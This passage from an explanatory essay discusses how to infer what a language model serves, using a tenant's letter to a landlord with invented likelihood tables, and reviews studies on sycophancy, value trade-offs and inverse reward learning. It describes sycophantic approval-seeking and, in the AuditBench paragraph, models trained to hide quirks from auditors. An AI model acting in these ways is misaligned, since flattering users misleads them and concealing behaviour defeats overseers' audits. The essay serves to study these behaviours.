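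Deciding what belongs to habit is harder. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five families of open models through 13 checkpoints, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the released version. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint after further training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that most of the model families it measured were sycophantic to some degree before that training, and that later stages raised or lowered the amount.

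Suppose a tenant mentions that a friend thinks a week's notice is enough, and the model writes a letter giving a week. Approval-seeking could explain this, but a base model might do the same. An analyst who assumed that habits were neutral would count the letter as evidence for the approval hypothesis, even though P0 already predicts it.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Even with values and habits settled, a hypothesis needs *auxiliary assumptions* before it predicts anything. These are about the model's situation rather than its target, and three of them matter most for the landlord request.

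The prediction depends partly on what the model understood. "I'm moving out" could be formal notice, or a courtesy to a landlord who has already agreed to the date. A warning about notice helps only in the first case.

Another is what the model believes about the user. If the model assumes the tenant has checked the lease, the warning loses its value. Changing D from 2 to 0 in the calculation above lowers the probability of a warning from 0.45 to 0.08, though the model serves the tenant's interests just as before.

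The prediction also depends on what the model is able to do. A model that has never learned that tenants owe notice cannot warn anyone about it, and one running inside an app that displays only the letter may have nowhere to put the warning.

The setting b doesn't cover such limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the exponential rule models failures to choose the best option, not learning. The rule treats lapses as random, whereas a model that doesn't know the law will leave out the warning every time. An analyst who treated these omissions as random would conclude, after enough letters, that the model was indifferent to the tenant's money.

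*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. The paper shows that if auxiliary assumptions place no limits on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. A model that always warns tenants in its letters might value their welfare and act on it competently, but it would write the same letters if it valued their ruin and always chose the action that was worst by its own standard.

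Reading more letters wouldn't separate the two, because in the argument the observer already knows the agent's entire behaviour. Preferring the simpler description doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the reward and the planner produces a description about as simple as the original, and that some absurd descriptions are simpler than the sensible one. They conclude that a reward function has no defined likelihood until someone specifies how probable each planner is.

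The noisy-choice formula supplies that missing assumption. With b above 0, it rules out the planner that works backwards. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately allow that planner, since a system that reliably does badly by some standard is as predictable as one that reliably does well. Ruling it out is reasonable for language models, but it is an assumption that their replies did not establish.

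An observer could too easily rescue a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption afterwards, for example by deciding that the model must have thought the tenant knew the lease. To prevent this, Sober restricts which auxiliary assumptions a hypothesis may use. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that his restriction is too severe, because it would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. Whether or not it is too severe for arguments about living things, an observer of language models can be strict, because many of the assumptions are easy to test. For example, the observer can ask the model in a separate conversation how much notice tenants usually owe.

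An observer can also change the request. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the reply changes. In their example, a user reports a heart attack and the model tells the user to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on the way and the model switches to recommending aspirin, then its first reply was aimed at getting an ambulance called. In the landlord example, the observer could add "I've already checked the notice period" to the request. A model that gives the warning for the tenant's benefit should now mostly leave it out, while a model that attaches warnings out of habit should still include it.

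### The landlord request in numbers

The table gives a full set of invented probabilities for the four types of letter. They replace the simpler figures of 0.6 and 0.2 used earlier for a warning. Under the approval hypothesis, the user is the judge.

| Hypothesis | A: bare letter | B: blanks to fill | C: polish and praise | D: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | .70 | .20 | .05 | .05 |
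| Intended meaning | .25 | .50 | .10 | .15 |
| User's approval | .10 | .35 | .35 | .20 |
| User interest | .10 | .40 | .05 | .45 |
| Developer values | .15 | .45 | .05 | .35 |

Each row adds up to 1. The formula above produced the user-interest row. The developer-values row resembles it because the published rules overlap with the user's interests. The approval row includes some probability of a warning because some tenants would be grateful for one.

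A likelihood ratio divides one entry in a column by another in the same column. If the model sends a letter with blanks, the ratio for intended meaning over user interest is .50/.40, or 1.25, which is about one deciban. If it adds a warning, the ratio for user interest over intended meaning is .45/.15, or 3. The warning barely favors user interest over developer values, with a ratio of .45/.35, or 1.29. Praise is the most informative reply here, with a ratio of .35/.05, or 7, for approval over user interest.

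How strongly a reply counts as evidence depends on which hypotheses are being compared. The bare letter favours the literal-instruction hypothesis over user interest by 7 to 1, but it is equally likely under approval and user interest. If someone thought the five hypotheses equally likely beforehand and considered no others, a warning would make user interest the most probable at only 38%, followed by developer values at 29%.

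These ratios depend on the auxiliary assumptions. If the model believed that the tenant had checked the lease, the warning would have a probability of 0.08 under user interest. If its probability under intended meaning stayed at 0.15, the ratio of user interest to intended meaning would fall from 3 to about 0.5, and the warning would count slightly against user interest.

### Where the probabilities could come from

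With the right values, the noisy-choice formula can produce any row of probabilities above zero, so the formula alone rules out none of them. A test is therefore informative only if the probabilities come from a source other than the replies under test.

The easiest way to get a prediction is to reason about what a model with each target would do and write down the expected numbers before seeing any replies. The blog post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* makes the demanding requirement that the analyst be able to "mentally inhabit" a world in which each hypothesis is true, even the hypotheses that seem unlikely. It also suggests that the numbers are probably wrong if the invented ratios have an enormous product but no individual observation seemed surprising.

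Critics can easily inspect written arguments, but few people can tell a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.10 just by thinking about it. That difference matters most for rare replies. If praise had a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05 under the user-interest hypothesis, with the extra 0.05 taken from the warnings, the ratio would fall from 7 to 3.5.

A panel makes the prediction depend less on one person's imagination. The organiser might ask fifty people how many letters in a hundred would carry a warning if the model served only the tenant's interests. Housing advisers would be better qualified than tenants to answer that question. For the approval hypothesis, a panel of tenants can rate the letters instead of guessing, because the hypothesis is about their approval.

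But panel members disagree even about easier questions. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from studies from 2020 to 2022 in which people judged texts produced by language models. Annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. Averaging can hide such splits. If half the panel answers 0.9 and half answers 0.1, the average is 0.5, which matches nobody's view of the hypothesis.

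Instead of relying on opinion, an observer can predict what each target would produce by prompting a model to play it. The observer tells the model to act purely in the user's interests, sends the landlord request several hundred times and counts the types of letter, then does the same for the other targets. The replies share the model's habits of style, which is useful if the model under study is the same one. But the model may exaggerate the target, putting a warning in every letter because the prompt has drawn attention to the tenant's welfare. A model that plays a target on request is also following an instruction, which makes it a doubtful example of serving anything else.

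The wording of the prompt matters too. Ward and colleagues found that the consistency of a model's traits varied with size, further training and prompting. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered smaller models' scores on their measure of helpful intentions and raised larger models' scores. In some contexts, truthfulness and harmfulness mirrored the model's earlier behaviour in the conversation, so each trial should start in a new conversation. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but this precaution takes almost no effort.

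The most direct method is to measure a *model organism*, a model that researchers have trained to have a known disposition. If they trained one organism to each target and gave all of them the landlord request, the counts would estimate the rows of the table. *AuditBench* (2026) is a suite of models with known hidden behaviours, built to test methods of finding them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes how the suite's makers instil a narrow quirk through example conversations or invented documents, and then train the model to hide the quirk from questioners. Training a model to hide its quirk is useful for testing auditors, but here it would add an unwanted disposition unrelated to the target. None of the suite's quirks matches any of the five targets, though other researchers have trained organisms to please a single authority.

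Training a model to have a disposition doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Treating the other six as pure examples of their documented behaviour would have made the likelihoods wrong. The method is also somewhat circular, because the trainer has to choose examples of "serving the user's interests" and so has to decide by argument what that looks like.

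Counting also introduces sampling error. If 5 letters in 100 contain praise, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With approval fixed at 0.35, the ratio of 7 could be anywhere from about 3 to 17. If no letter contains praise, the raw estimate is zero and the ratio is infinite, which a sample of 100 can't justify. Adding one imaginary letter of each type before counting avoids this and gives praise a probability of 1/104.

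None of these methods is good enough to rely on alone. A sensible procedure would be to write down an argued table first, measure at least one row with prompted or trained models, and report the ratio as a range where the methods disagree. If one method gives 3 and another gives 0.8, we can't yet say which hypothesis the letter supports.

### Averaging over what a hypothesis leaves open

Hypotheses often have settings that nobody has fixed, such as b, the model's beliefs about the tenant, or the identity of the judge. Choosing the setting that best fits the observed reply makes vague hypotheses look successful.

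Suppose an approval hypothesis doesn't name its judge, and there are four possible judges, each of whom prefers a different type of letter. Under each judge, the model produces the preferred type with a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three with a probability of 0.05. If the model produces a warning, a defender of the hypothesis can pick the judge who likes warnings and claim a likelihood of 0.85, well above the 0.45 under the user-interest hypothesis. But the defender could have claimed 0.85 for a bare letter, or any other type, by picking a different judge.

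We can avoid this by averaging over the settings, as the earlier calculation did for the model's knowledge of notice periods, with weights chosen before the reply arrives. This average is the *marginal likelihood*. With equal weights on the four judges, the marginal likelihood of a warning is (0.85 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)/4, or 0.25. The warning now favours user interest by 0.45/0.25, or 1.8 to 1. The vague hypothesis gives each type of letter a probability of 0.25, since the probabilities have to add up to 1 and can't all be 0.85. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) describes the same effect in statistical models, where the average favours a model that makes a high proportion of good predictions before the data come in and automatically penalises one that is too flexible.

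Statisticians measure the penalty by the *Occam factor*, which *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) defines as the marginal likelihood divided by the best likelihood that any setting achieves. It lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.25/0.85, or 0.29. For a setting that can take any value in a range, it is roughly the share of the range that fits the data, according to *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014). Each additional setting multiplies the factor by its own share. If a tenth of the range fits for each of three settings, the marginal likelihood is about a thousandth of the best likelihood.

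A flexible hypothesis can still win if the evidence consistently favors the same setting. Suppose three tenants make the request independently and all three get warnings. The probability of this is 0.85³, or 0.614, under the judge who likes warnings, and the average over the four judges is 0.154. Under the user-interest hypothesis, it is 0.45³, or 0.091, so the approval hypothesis is now ahead by 1.7 to 1.

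*The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) explains why the penalty stops growing. The log marginal likelihood equals a measure of fit minus a flexibility term, which measures how far the data have concentrated belief on particular settings. The three warnings have raised the probability of the warning-loving judge from 1/4 to almost 1. The penalty for learning who the judge is has therefore reached a factor of four, and further warnings will barely increase it.

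The same averaging applies to b. Suppose the user-interest hypothesis gives equal probability to three levels of consistency, at which each point of value multiplies a reply's weight by 1, 3 or 9. The probability of a warning is then 0.15, 0.45 or 0.75, which again averages 0.45. The probability of praise is 0.15, 0.05 or 0.01, which averages 0.07. If the approval row stays the same, the ratio for approval over user interest when the model praises the tenant drops from 7 to 5. MacDermott and colleagues use the best-fitting b instead of an average. That suits their purpose of measuring how well a goal can account for a system's behaviour, but with only a few replies it would favour whichever hypothesis could be adjusted more.

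The averages depend on the weights. If someone had put 70% on the judge who likes warnings and 10% on each of the others, the approval hypothesis would have given the first warning a probability of 0.61, higher than user interest gave it. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a nuclear physics work that uses the same method, reports that this sensitivity leads some statisticians and scientists to give up on Bayes factors. It also points out that a hypothesis isn't penalised for a setting the data don't constrain. For example, adding a setting for how much the judge enjoys limericks wouldn't change the approval hypothesis's average on a thousand letters to landlords. The average therefore penalises only flexibility that could have changed the predictions for the observed replies.

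## What have fitted models of choice found in real language models?

Instead of writing down probabilities in advance, a researcher can estimate a model's values from its choices. The researcher assumes a rule that turns values into choices, then finds the values that best fit the choices the model made. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with language models. Each assumed one kind of chooser and estimated its weights. None compared rival target hypotheses, such as approval against user interest, so inferring what a model serves from their estimates takes further reasoning.

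### What to say about a bad cake

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 13 situations in which someone asks for an opinion of their work, such as a cake, a poem or a presentation. The situations come from a 2020 study of polite speech in people by Yoon and colleagues. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion in stars, such as one out of five for a friend's cake, and the model picks one of eight remarks, made from four descriptive words and their negations ("not amazing", for example).

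Yoon's formula for polite speech is a version of the noisy-choice formula without the habit term. The value of a remark is a weighted sum of three parts:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

- Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears the remark infers the true number of stars.
- Kindness is the number of stars that the listener will, on average, believe the cake got.
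- Appearance is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This balance, written φ, runs from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative).

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the choice. The cake deserves one star, and the speaker can say only "not good" or "not amazing". After "not good", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.6 and expects 1.5 stars on average. After "not amazing", the probability is 0.3 and the average is 2.5 stars. The example leaves out appearance and sets the consistency of choice (b in the noisy-choice formula) at 4. A speaker with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness then says "not good" 81% of the time, while a speaker who weights them equally says it 35% of the time. Hearing "not good" therefore favours the first set of weights by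 a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Fitting the formula means starting from a uniform prior and doing this for every possible set of weights, using all of the observed choices.

The calculation depends on what the model takes each remark to mean. Murthy and colleagues tested this with separate yes-or-no questions for each remark, such as whether a speaker who gave the cake a given number of stars thought it was "not amazing". This is a good way to handle an auxiliary assumption. A model that misunderstood "not amazing" as a harsh verdict might choose it out of honesty, and without the separate questions the formula would count that choice as kindness.

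A study of people by Yoon and colleagues provides a benchmark. When asked to be both informative and kind, people turned to indirect remarks, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The fitted φ was 0.49 when people tried to be informative, 0.37 when they tried to be kind and 0.36 when they tried to be both.

Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three budgets for reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models write out before they answer. Models that reasoned put more weight on information relative to kindness. An earlier version of the paper reports that this relative weight, φ, rose by 0.21 with a low budget and 0.19 with a medium one, which was not a significant difference. In that version, the weight on information itself rose significantly for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not for Google's. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because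 some comparisons are between different models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o without reasoning and o4-mini with it.

Instructions also had a large effect on the fitted weights, so the weights describe a model together with its prompt. Telling the models to be informative, or to make someone feel good, moved their weights in the expected direction, and further than the same instructions moved people's. According to *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, a summary from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where some of the researchers work, models often put informing above kindness by default, but a prompt can easily push them into a highly sycophantic pattern.

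### How preference training changed the weights

Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, making eight combinations. They fitted the formula at regular points during training. One dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of synthetic ratings that emphasise following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, puts more emphasis on harmlessness.

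The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the algorithm. In the earlier version's results, Qwen weighted information more heavily than Llama throughout, and both models put more weight on kindness after training on HH-RLHF than after training on UltraFeedback.

The approval hypothesis with a training grader as judge predicts that different graders will produce different models. Here they did, in the direction their ratings would suggest. The small size of the effect is harder to interpret, because Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, and the program that scored replies for one of the algorithms had learned from parts of both sets. The starting models had also already been through instruction training, so some of their apparent influence could come from earlier graders.

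### Accuracy against approval

A high weight on information is evidence that the model doesn't simply flatter, at least under the prompt used to measure that weight. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other hypotheses. A model that served the baker's interests might give an honest verdict so that the next cake would be better, and a model that sought a training grader's approval might give the same verdict because graders had rewarded accuracy.

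The weight on kindness doesn't measure approval either, because kindness in the formula depends on what the baker comes to believe about the cake, while approval depends on what a judge thinks of the reply. The appearance term is closer to approval, but a speaker may want to appear honest. The user is whoever typed the multiple-choice question, not the baker. In one wording, the user asks what the speaker "would be most likely to say", so a model could answer by predicting ordinary human manners.

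Murthy and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic speaker would project kindness and care a lot about appearance, but care little about informing or actually being kind. In the earlier version of their paper, they found no strong example of this pattern and proposed trying the method on models trained to be sycophantic. In the later version, they list diagnosing sycophancy as one use of the method. A model known to be sycophantic would provide a strong test, because a good fit alone cannot show that the fitted weights mean what their names suggest.

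The fitted weights predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random, so they capture something real about the models' choices. But random weights are a weak baseline, and nobody tested whether a formula built on approval would predict the same choices just as well.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The polite-speech formula allows a speaker to value only three things, while *inverse reinforcement learning* allows a wider range. It infers from behaviour a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain the behaviour. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a prior over many reward functions and updates it according to how probable each one makes the observed behaviour, which gives a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

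*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied the Bayesian method to language models. Its forerunner, a 2024 study by an overlapping team, used a maximum-margin method. The 2025 team trained copies of small open models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the grader. They then had the original and the trained copy continue the same prompts, and tried to recover the reward from the pairs of texts. Because they had chosen the reward themselves, they could check the recovered one against it.

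Their method turns each text into a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state, and assumes that the reward R is a weighted sum of those numbers. The probability that the trained copy's text y beats the original's text z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (R(y) − R(z))))

where a is fixed in advance. This is the noisy-choice formula for two options with equal habits.

Different weights can explain the same pairs equally well. Suppose every text in the experiment contains exactly as many exclamation marks as insults. A reward that takes off two points per insult, one that takes off two points per exclamation mark, and one that takes off a point for each would all give the same probabilities for every pair. More pairs of this kind would not help distinguish them. A single text with an exclamation mark and no insult could begin to do so. Overlapping target hypotheses raise the same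 problem.

### What the width of the posterior measures

A wide posterior means many different rewards fit the evidence. Bou and colleagues measure width by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the plausible weights fill a smaller volume. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, with each round's posterior serving as the next round's prior.

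The fall of 701 that they call dramatic is a total over all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has its own weight, the standard deviation of a typical weight falls by only about 16%.

The posterior also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. If the true reward has another form, the posterior can still narrow around a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums are restrictive for complex behaviour.

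Another problem is that the method's approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. In the example with the insults, the evidence determines the sum of two weights but leaves the difference between them completely open. Ignoring this connection tends to make each weight seem better known than it is, so the method is most likely to understate the kind of ambiguity it is supposed to measure.

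### Testing the inferred reward

In one test, the inferred reward ranked the trained copy's text higher in about 75% of text pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, where the grader rewarded helpfulness, both figures were about 73%.

In another test, inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts made the posterior less certain about the resulting texts. Uncertainty about the reward separated these texts from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's own output. This is probably the most useful result for anyone studying gap-filling, because it suggests that an observer can use the width of a posterior to tell when a request is too unlike the earlier evidence.

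Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model with the inferred reward. Rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. With the first-round reward, the model learned to produce nonsensical fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. In a separate comparison, one round of inference ranked pairs as accurately as five rounds did (76.0% against 75.2%), so ranking accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

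Retraining a model with an inferred reward is a severe test of that reward, because training pushes the model towards any text the reward overrates. But success on toxicity prompts shows only that the inferred and true rewards lead to similar behaviour on those prompts, so Bou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as recovering the model's true objective.

The experiment also can't distinguish a model that avoids toxic language from one that avoids whatever the classifier marks as toxic. The approval hypothesis describes the second model, with the training grader as judge. Separating the two would require pairs that include many texts the classifier gets wrong, such as a polite text that it marks as toxic.

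### Fairness in a game about money

The Federal Reserve staff working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the main experiment, the model offers another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps the whole pot, so a model that cares only about money should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing every time.

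To estimate how much the models disliked inequality, Cook and colleagues fitted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt developed for people. For offers up to half of the pot, the value of an offer is

value = (1 − p) − g × (1 − 2p)

The first part is what the player keeps, and g measures the player's dislike of getting more than the other player. A separate penalty applies to offers above half. Offering one more cent costs the player a cent but narrows the gap by two, so an even split is the best choice when g is above 0.5. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of g range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Llama 4 Maverick's, which is 0.17. Gemma 3 never varied its offer, so its g could not be estimated. The human averages that Cook and colleagues cite for the two penalties convert to 0.42 and 0.49. By this measure, most of the models were more averse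 to inequality than people are.

### What happens when the wording changes

Offers from several models depended heavily on the point of view in the prompt, so their preference for fairness may be less settled than the estimate suggests. The prompt either asked the model to advise Player A, addressed it as a player, or described the game from outside and then asked it to play Player A. The table shows the average offers implied by Cook and colleagues' regressions when the prompt doesn't ask for reasons, ignoring the very small effects of pot size.

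| Model | Advises Player A | Addressed as a player | Told to play Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoff structure, a technique they call *prompt masking*. A trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount of p on a position worth $100,000, and keeps the full value if the buyer refuses. Offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

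A model with one fixed set of weights on the two players' money should make the same offers in every version, so the fixed-weights hypothesis fails for the models whose offers changed.

A stable target of another kind could still explain the change. A model that serves the user's interests should tell Player A to keep the money, because it is advising Player A. It might still share when it plays the game itself and no user's money is at stake. A model that follows intended meaning should assume that a currency trader wants a profit and that someone dividing a pot with another person may care about fairness. The disguise preserves the payoffs but removes the other person, who could be the reason for sharing. Cook and colleagues chose some of the disguises to increase social distance.

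Finding disguises that worked took considerable trial and error, so the results are good evidence that wording can change the estimates but poor evidence of how much an ordinary rewording would change them.

A model that misunderstands the game could also appear to value fairness. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that offers of around 40 to 50% are commonly accepted. That reason makes sense in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game the proposer loses nothing if the offer is refused. If Phi 4 was acting on the reason it gave, its offer may have come from caution about losing the money, which would appear in the formula as a dislike of inequality. Stated reasons can be unreliable, so the example doesn't prove this happened. An observer could check by asking the model, before it chooses, what each player receives after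 a refusal.

### Patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues also gave the models a harder problem. An unemployed worker receives a benefit and a new wage offer each day, and must decide whether to accept the offer permanently or wait for a better one. They used the lowest wage a model accepts to calculate its discount factor, the value it places on income one period later compared with income now.

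The average estimates of the discount factor fell between 0.2 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for nearly every model even under a single wording. Changing the wording also shifted the estimates, in different directions for different models. With the other conditions near their averages, describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimate from about 0.18 to 0.64 and lowered Phi 4's from about 0.58 to 0.20. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, hardly ever behaved in a way that any discount factor could explain.

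These estimates probably don't measure patience. At a factor of 0.8 a day, a dollar due in a month is worth about a tenth of a cent today. The prompts also stated the worker's daily chance of dying. A higher chance should make a worker less choosy, but it made almost no difference to the lowest wage most models accepted. The models seem more likely to have used a rule of thumb, such as accepting any wage that is good compared with the average. The formula couldn't represent such a rule, so fitting it still produced a discount factor.

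The job-search analysis includes one comparison between rival models of choice. For each experiment, Cook and colleagues tested whether a strategy with a cut-off wage described the replies better than a constant chance of accepting any offer, after penalizing the extra parameters. This can show whether a language model has a consistent strategy, but not whom the strategy serves.

### From weights to priorities

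Estimated weights can be used to compare hypotheses if researchers decide beforehand which weights each hypothesis allows. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1, with values above one half assigned to one hypothesis and values below it to a rival. Under a uniform prior, the two start at even odds. If 95% of the posterior is then above one half, the Bayes factor for the first hypothesis is 0.95/0.05, or 19. None of the three studies assigned ranges of weights to target hypotheses. In the cake experiment, the hypotheses of user interest and developer values might well allow the same range.

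*Inverse constitution learning*, a 2026 proposal, would try to reconstruct the constitution, or set of priorities, that a model acts on from its behaviour, explanations and internal activity, rather than train the model on a written one. The reconstruction would have to specify which priorities give way to which, and under what pressure. For example, it might show that helpfulness yields to avoiding harm, and predict at what point this happens in new requests. Proponents argue that researchers need such a method because several sets of priorities can fit the same training equally well.

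The proposal is a research plan with no results yet. Its focus on conflicts is promising because the hypotheses disagree most about requests like the short note from the tenant leaving on Friday. A reconstructed constitution might contain the rule "warn about serious costs even when the user asks for brevity". If the model warned that tenant, that would support the rule over one that puts brevity first. It would not show whether the model follows the rule for the tenant's sake or because graders rewarded warnings.

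## Why do most gap-filling observations say so little?

A polite letter to the landlord with a blank for the moving date is a sensible reply to the tenant's request, but it barely helps an observer work out what the model serves. Using the invented probabilities in the landlord table, an observer who started with 20% on each hypothesis would end with 26% on intended meaning, 24% on developer values, 21% on user interest, 18% on the user's approval and 11% on literal instruction.

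So the letter is some evidence against the literal-instruction hypothesis, but it barely changes how likely the other four are. All four correctly predicted the letter, and a correct prediction is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that its rivals predicted something else.

Looking at all four types of letter doesn't help much. If the user-interest hypothesis is true, each case favours it over developer values by about 0.1 decibans on average, a tenth of the smallest change in evidence that Good thought a person could perceive.

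The hypotheses agree so often partly because of what people leave out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that omissions aren't random, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The tenant doesn't ask for a polite letter because hardly anyone would want a rude one. Politeness is what the tenant means, likes and benefits from, and the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic would call for it too. When these considerations conflict, as they do over a costly notice period, a careful user is more likely to have said what they want.

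According to the same paper, what seems obvious to the writer can still have several reasonable readings. Even then, a letter based on a wrong guess about what the tenant wants tends to fail under all three hypotheses. The model has to guess correctly to do what the tenant meant or to win the tenant's approval, and often to serve the tenant's interests.

### Requirements that nobody stated

*What Prompts Don't Say* measures how often Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and a script or a language model checked the replies against the full list.

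In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The table shows how often models reached that level for different kinds of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every reply | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
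| Brainstormed by a language model | 40.0% |
| Suggested by errors in models' replies | 21.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on where the requirements came from. About 42% of them came from an analysis that looked for things smaller models had left out, so, as expected, models seldom supplied them. If the requirements had come only from developers' prompts, the overall figure would have been 65.2%.

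The 65.2% result fits the intended-meaning hypothesis, because the models supplied unasked what real developers wanted, but a model that sought a training grader's approval would do much the same. The paper explains the high score on format by saying that such requirements are nearly universal, so companies have probably built them in during later training. Graders presumably reward an opening summary because readers like one. If the intended-meaning hypothesis gave the summary a probability of 0.70 and the approval hypothesis gave it 0.65, seeing one would give a likelihood ratio of 1.08, or about a third of a deciban.

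Even the literal-instruction hypothesis accounts for part of the list. A product description meets "no Markdown syntax" and "no prompts such as 'click add to cart'" by leaving things out, and a model that did only what the instructions literally asked for would leave them out too.

The conditional requirements look more promising because they include warning travellers about the weather, which serves their interests whether or not they think to ask. Suppose a model that served travellers' interests would give a relevant warning 60% of the time, and one that sought their approval would do so 30% of the time. A missing warning would then favour the approval hypothesis by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to 1. But *What Prompts Don't Say* suggests that models struggle with conditional requirements because corner cases are hard to predict, so a model that serves travellers' interests may also omit a monsoon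 warning because it failed to anticipate the need for one.

We can't get these probabilities from the 22.9% figure either. A model that gave a warning in 90% of the cases that needed one would miss the 98% threshold and count as not having guessed. The figure could also err in the other direction, because the checker passed any reply to which the condition didn't apply.

### Guesses that change with the prompt and the version

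The models' guesses were also unstable. When a prompt left out a requirement, the rate at which models met it varied across prompts that differed only in which other requirements they included. The standard deviation was 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated requirements.

A model that served the developer's meaning might reasonably use those other requirements as clues. For example, a developer who asks for an explanation that beginners can follow may not want a long account of error handling, and the paper found that these two requirements conflict. But sensible use of clues can't explain most of the variation, because after the researchers excluded conflicting requirements, the variation was still between 7% and 8% for unstated requirements, compared with 0.8% for stated ones.

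Model updates had a similar effect. Between versions, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost double the rate for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to make its product descriptions easy to skim.

Shoppers probably didn't stop wanting skimmable descriptions that summer, so the change fits poorly with a model that closely tracks their interests. It fits better with a change in what training graders rewarded. But a change in stylistic habits could produce the same drop without any change in what the model serves, so this is weak evidence that the model serves graders' approval. The result is more useful as a warning against pooling replies from different versions of a model as if they all came from one set of probabilities.

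No independent replication seems to have appeared. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the test on health advice and lesson planning, where the models guessed only 25.1% of the requirements. Format requirements and those from developers' prompts were again easier to guess, and an update was again more likely to worsen performance on unstated requirements (4.3%) than on stated ones (2.3%). They report that the results also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are now old. In the main experiment, o3-mini guessed more than Llama did, so newer models may well guess even more. That would be good for users, but observers would see even more replies that every hypothesis predicted.

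### Obeying one added sentence

Models can also fill gaps with facts. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, some parts of which the texts didn't cover. In one case, the user asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge for migrants, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the text explains who pays and whom the scheme covers, but not what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

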